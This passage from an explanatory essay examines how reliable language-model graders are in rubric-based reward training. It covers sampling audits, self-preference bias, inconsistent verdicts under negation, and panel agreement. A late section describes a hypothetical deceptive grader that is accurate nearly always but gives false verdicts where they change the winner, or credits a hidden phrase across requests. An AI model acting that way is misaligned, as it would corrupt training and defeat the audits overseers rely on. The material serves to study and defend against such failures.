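Some designs also make it easier to prove a verdict wrong. If a grader answers yes to "Names the right diagnosis", a doctor can read the response and say whether that is true. It is much harder to prove that ArmoRM's 0.62 for correctness should have been 0.48, or that an overall rating of 6 should have been 8. People can check only part of a rule-based reward, because OpenAI's total also includes the score of an ordinary reward model.

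### How much one false verdict can change

With explicit aggregation and yes-or-no verdicts, a false verdict changes the score by at most the item's weight divided by the total weight. In the bicarbonate rubric, that is 0.3/5.3, or 0.06, for the optional item and 1.0/5.3, or 0.19, for an essential one. The grader can't give style more weight than the dose, so to favor a stylish answer with the wrong dose, it has to record a false verdict that someone could later find. With implicit aggregation, it could give that answer a high rating without recording a false verdict on any item.

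The limit offers little protection on heavily weighted items. In the first example rubric, with weights of 5, 1 and 1, response A had the right diagnosis and scored 5/7, while B scored 2/7. If the grader wrongly credits B with the diagnosis, B scores 7/7 and wins, even though the other five of the six verdicts are correct.

### Checking 300 verdicts

Nobody can check every verdict. Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set had about 20,000 prompts, and at 120 verdicts per prompt a single pass produces 2.4 million. People can check a random sample instead. Suppose they check 300 verdicts and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, and the verdicts are independent, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit:

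p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When the checks find no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of verdicts checked, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks without an error. An error rate of 1% would still mean 24,000 wrong verdicts in that pass.

A sample with no errors is also unlikely with current graders. The best grader in OpenAI's study was right on 93.6% of propositions, so 300 checks would find about 19 errors. That would put the true error rate between about 4% and 10%. Auditors would disagree with each other on many medical items, as the physicians did on HealthBench, and some of the mistakes they attributed to the grader would be their own.

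A low average error rate can hide an item that is often graded wrongly. If auditors check ten verdicts on each of a rubric's 30 items and find no errors, the limit on the overall error rate is the same, about 1%. For any single item, however, ten clean checks only show that the error rate is below 26%. It makes sense to check more verdicts on the items with the largest weights, and more of the verdicts that gave credit, since those are the ones a policy can exploit.

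The limit holds only for responses like those in the sample. Training changes the responses, and in the Scale AI experiments with a weak grader, a growing share of the newly earned credit was undeserved as training went on. An audit of the untrained policy's responses would have missed much of that. Developers would need to regularly sample and audit the current policy's responses.

### The same error rate can do different damage

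Suppose a grader gets 5% of its verdicts wrong on a rubric of 30 equally weighted items, an average of 1.5 errors per response. If the errors are random, some add credit and others remove it, so they partly cancel. But if all the errors are false credits and go to the quarter of responses that praise the user, each of those responses gets credit for six items it failed, which raises its score by 0.20. Auditors would find the same 5% error rate in both cases.

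Auditors should therefore do more than count errors. They should separate false credits from false denials and compare the error rates for different kinds of responses. To do this, they have to guess which responses the grader might favor, and the most obvious candidates are responses the grader wrote itself.

### Do graders favor their own answers?

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with items that a program can check. Twelve models answered requests with exact constraints, such as using no commas, and solved programming problems. The same 12 models then judged whether each answer met each constraint or passed each test. For every grader, the researchers calculated

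ratio = (share of its own failures that it credits) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it credits)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The researchers also used HealthBench. No program can determine the right verdicts there, so they used a majority vote of five models as the standard. The table shows the largest model from each family, plus GPT-oss-120B.

| Grader | Accuracy on programming items | Ratio: constraints | Ratio: programming | Ratio: HealthBench |
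|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

On the programming items, eight of the 12 graders clearly favored their own answers. GPT-5 was the most accurate grader, but it also had by far the highest ratio between the rate at which it credited its own failures and the rate at which it credited others' failures. A grader that credits 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of everyone else's has a ratio of 20 and is still right most of the time. On the simple constraints, only two graders had a ratio clearly above 1.

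A strong model's failures may also be subtler and harder for any grader to spot. To account for this, the researchers compared answers that the 12 graders found about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed near 14 on the two hardest groups, but GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.13 on the hardest group, with an uncertainty range that includes 1. Difficulty may therefore explain a good part of the effect for GPT-oss-120B.

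The bias extends to other models from the same family. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to give credit for failed programming items from the other GPT model as from unrelated models. *Play Favorites* (2025) also reports that GPT and Claude graders gave higher scores to other models from their own families, although one small Llama model graded its own answers more harshly.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the reference did, after adjusting for how generously it scored models in general. Self-preference was stronger on items that describe bad behavior, items about communication, and items about emergency referrals, where the stakes are often highest.

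### Do separate items reduce the bias?

Pombal and colleagues compared several ways of grading on the constraint task, leaving out the GPT-5 and Claude graders. Self-preference was much weaker when a grader judged items than when it chose between two answers, but about the same as when it read all the items and reported the fraction met as a single score. Judging one item per request led to slightly more self-preference than judging all of them together.

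*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared grading with and without criteria. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. The paper measures bias as the average rank the other seven models gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and its own model ranks it second, the bias is 2.

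The graders favored their own answers by an average of 1.22 places when they scored every answer on five criteria first, and by 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions with no criteria. All eight models showed this bias in the main test, from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the graders who had written each answer lowered the bias slightly, so they seem to respond to familiar style or reasoning more than to names.

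This doesn't settle whether a formula would help. Each criterion was rated from 0 to 5, and the final ranking didn't have to follow those ratings. GPT-5.6 Terra rated its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other models did, but still ranked them above 94% of competing answers. Terra may rate all answers strictly. The physicians' review was also incomplete, so the study compares the models with each other and not with clinicians.

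None of these experiments involved training. Under GRPO, a self-preference bonus would cancel out if every response in a group got it. But if the grader gave higher scores for certain habits of its own model family, and some responses showed those habits more than others, training would reinforce the habits. Choosing a grader from a different family than the policy is a simple precaution.

### Asking the same question in other words

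People can test a grader without knowing the right answer by asking it the same question in two ways. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 requirements for emotional-support conversations, such as asking about someone's situation before giving advice. They worded each requirement as a plain statement and as a negated statement with the same meaning. They also worded it as a rule with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice") and as an equivalent rule with an exception.

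Six inexpensive models judged both versions. With English wording, the verdict changed in 12.1% of the plain and negated pairs and 11.0% of the condition and exception pairs. With Korean wording, the figures were 14.1% and 14.9%. If two equivalent items get different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong, so a rate of 12% means that at least 6% of the verdicts were wrong.

Some of these changes were random, since the models sometimes gave different verdicts on identical requests. One was clearly a logical error, on a Korean item that required that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the counselor had summarized, then marked the item as violated. Someone who read only the explanation would have found nothing wrong. Another model wrote all the items and nobody reviewed them before the test, so a few pairs may not have been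 exactly equivalent.

Negation also causes trouble when models grade images. *NegT2IBench*, a test of image generators, also compares models that judge whether a picture meets a requirement. The benchmark's 2026 paper reports that six graders' agreement with the reference fell by 7.8 to 18.8 points when they had to judge negated statements. Changing a question from affirmative to negative should always have changed the answer, but one of the smaller models changed its answer only 40.7% of the time.

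In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench items and kept the responses the same. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's. The grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and an even older one wrote the reversed items. Some unchanged verdicts may also have been right, since a response that never mentions aspirin fails both "Recommends aspirin" and "Advises against aspirin".

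Ratings have a similar weakness. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed rating scales so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the ratings back. When GPT-4o-mini rated summaries twice on the normal scale, it gave the same rating 90% of the time. After the reversal, its ratings matched the originals only 65% of the time. Across seven graders and five benchmarks, agreement fell by more than 2 percentage points beyond the usual variation in 30 of 35 cases. Yes-or-no items avoid numerical scales, though a rubric in which "yes" is sometimes bad may cause similar confusion.

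Rewording or reordering a rubric can also shift scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports smaller shifts for a method that first converts the rubric into a fixed specification. An audit therefore applies only to the exact wording tested. After rewriting an item, developers can no longer use the old sample to estimate how accurately the grader answers it.

### When several graders agree

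Developers can also have several models grade each item and take the majority verdict. When Pombal and colleagues did this with five model families, the ratio on GPT-5's programming answers fell from 20.15 to 4.18, which is still a strong bias. The five graders also agreed more than expected by chance on items that every model had failed. The right verdict on those items was always no, so their agreement there came from shared mistakes.

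Using better models may not remove those shared mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that each company's more expensive model repeated the errors that its cheaper model shared with a classifier.

Disagreement within a panel can show which rubric items are unclear, but rewriting those items may only make the graders agree more with each other. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five graders disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the graders rose by 0.069, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement with human experts changed by −0.007, with an uncertainty range from −0.037 to 0.021. On HealthBench, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. Graders that agree may have settled on one reading of an item, possibly not the one the physicians intended.

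### A grader that lies on purpose

None of these studies tests a grader that deliberately gives false verdicts on chosen items. The closest is the planted-bias experiment by Wang and colleagues, which added the bonus to the overall score rather than to any single verdict. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulates graders that have become too harsh or too generous, but its distortions keep the responses in the same order. A deceptive grader could be accurate nearly all the time and give false verdicts only where they would change the winner.

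Separating judgments from weights allows some precautions against an untrustworthy grader, though so far only argument supports their value. Developers can draw the audit sample after the grader has answered, so that it can't tailor its verdicts to the sample. They can also withhold the weights. In Pombal and colleagues' HealthBench tests, the graders' prompts left out each item's points, which the official prompt includes. Without the weights, a grader has less information about which false verdict would affect the score most, although it could easily infer that a diagnosis counts for more than a greeting.

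Sending each item in a separate request keeps the grader's other verdicts out of its context. It doesn't prevent coordination, because the same model could apply the same hidden rule in every request, such as crediting any response that contains a certain phrase. To detect this, auditors would have to guess the phrase and then compare error rates for responses with and without it.

### Who wrote the question?

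Language models also write many of the rubrics, and *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests whether answers can exploit them. In one check, three Claude models graded the same two answers with the same rubric in each case. The comparison between the answers changed in only 4 of 60 cases, and the finding about exploitation never changed, though only ten cases involved a successful exploit. Replacing the grader is unlikely to help if the fault lies in the rubric. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that biased changes to a rubric can shift a grader's preferences, and that the shift can carry over into a policy trained on those preferences.

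In some systems, the separation is only nominal. In Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist experiments, one large model wrote the items, rated their importance and graded the responses, so it controlled everything except the formula. People can read and debate each of 21 propositions, but they can only sample from RubricHub's 110,000 rubrics. Even in the rubrics they read, a missing item is harder to notice than a wrong one.

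The items also contain value judgments that their short names don't show. Mu and colleagues define a judgmental response as one that criticizes the user's request or moral values. They define a helpful response as complete and accurate, and one of their examples is an answer that begins to explain how to build a bomb. The rules and weights determine separately whether the model should have helped, so someone who sees only a high probability for "helpful" could easily misread it.

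The research team also produced the labels used to measure the grader's 93.6% accuracy, so that figure measures agreement with the team's own reading of the definitions. Suppose a user asks how to drive home drunk without getting caught, and the model declines and adds that this would endanger other people. Readers may disagree about whether that reply is judgmental or a necessary warning. Mu and colleagues assume that the people responsible have settled such questions before anyone writes the propositions, and they leave that process outside the scope of their work.
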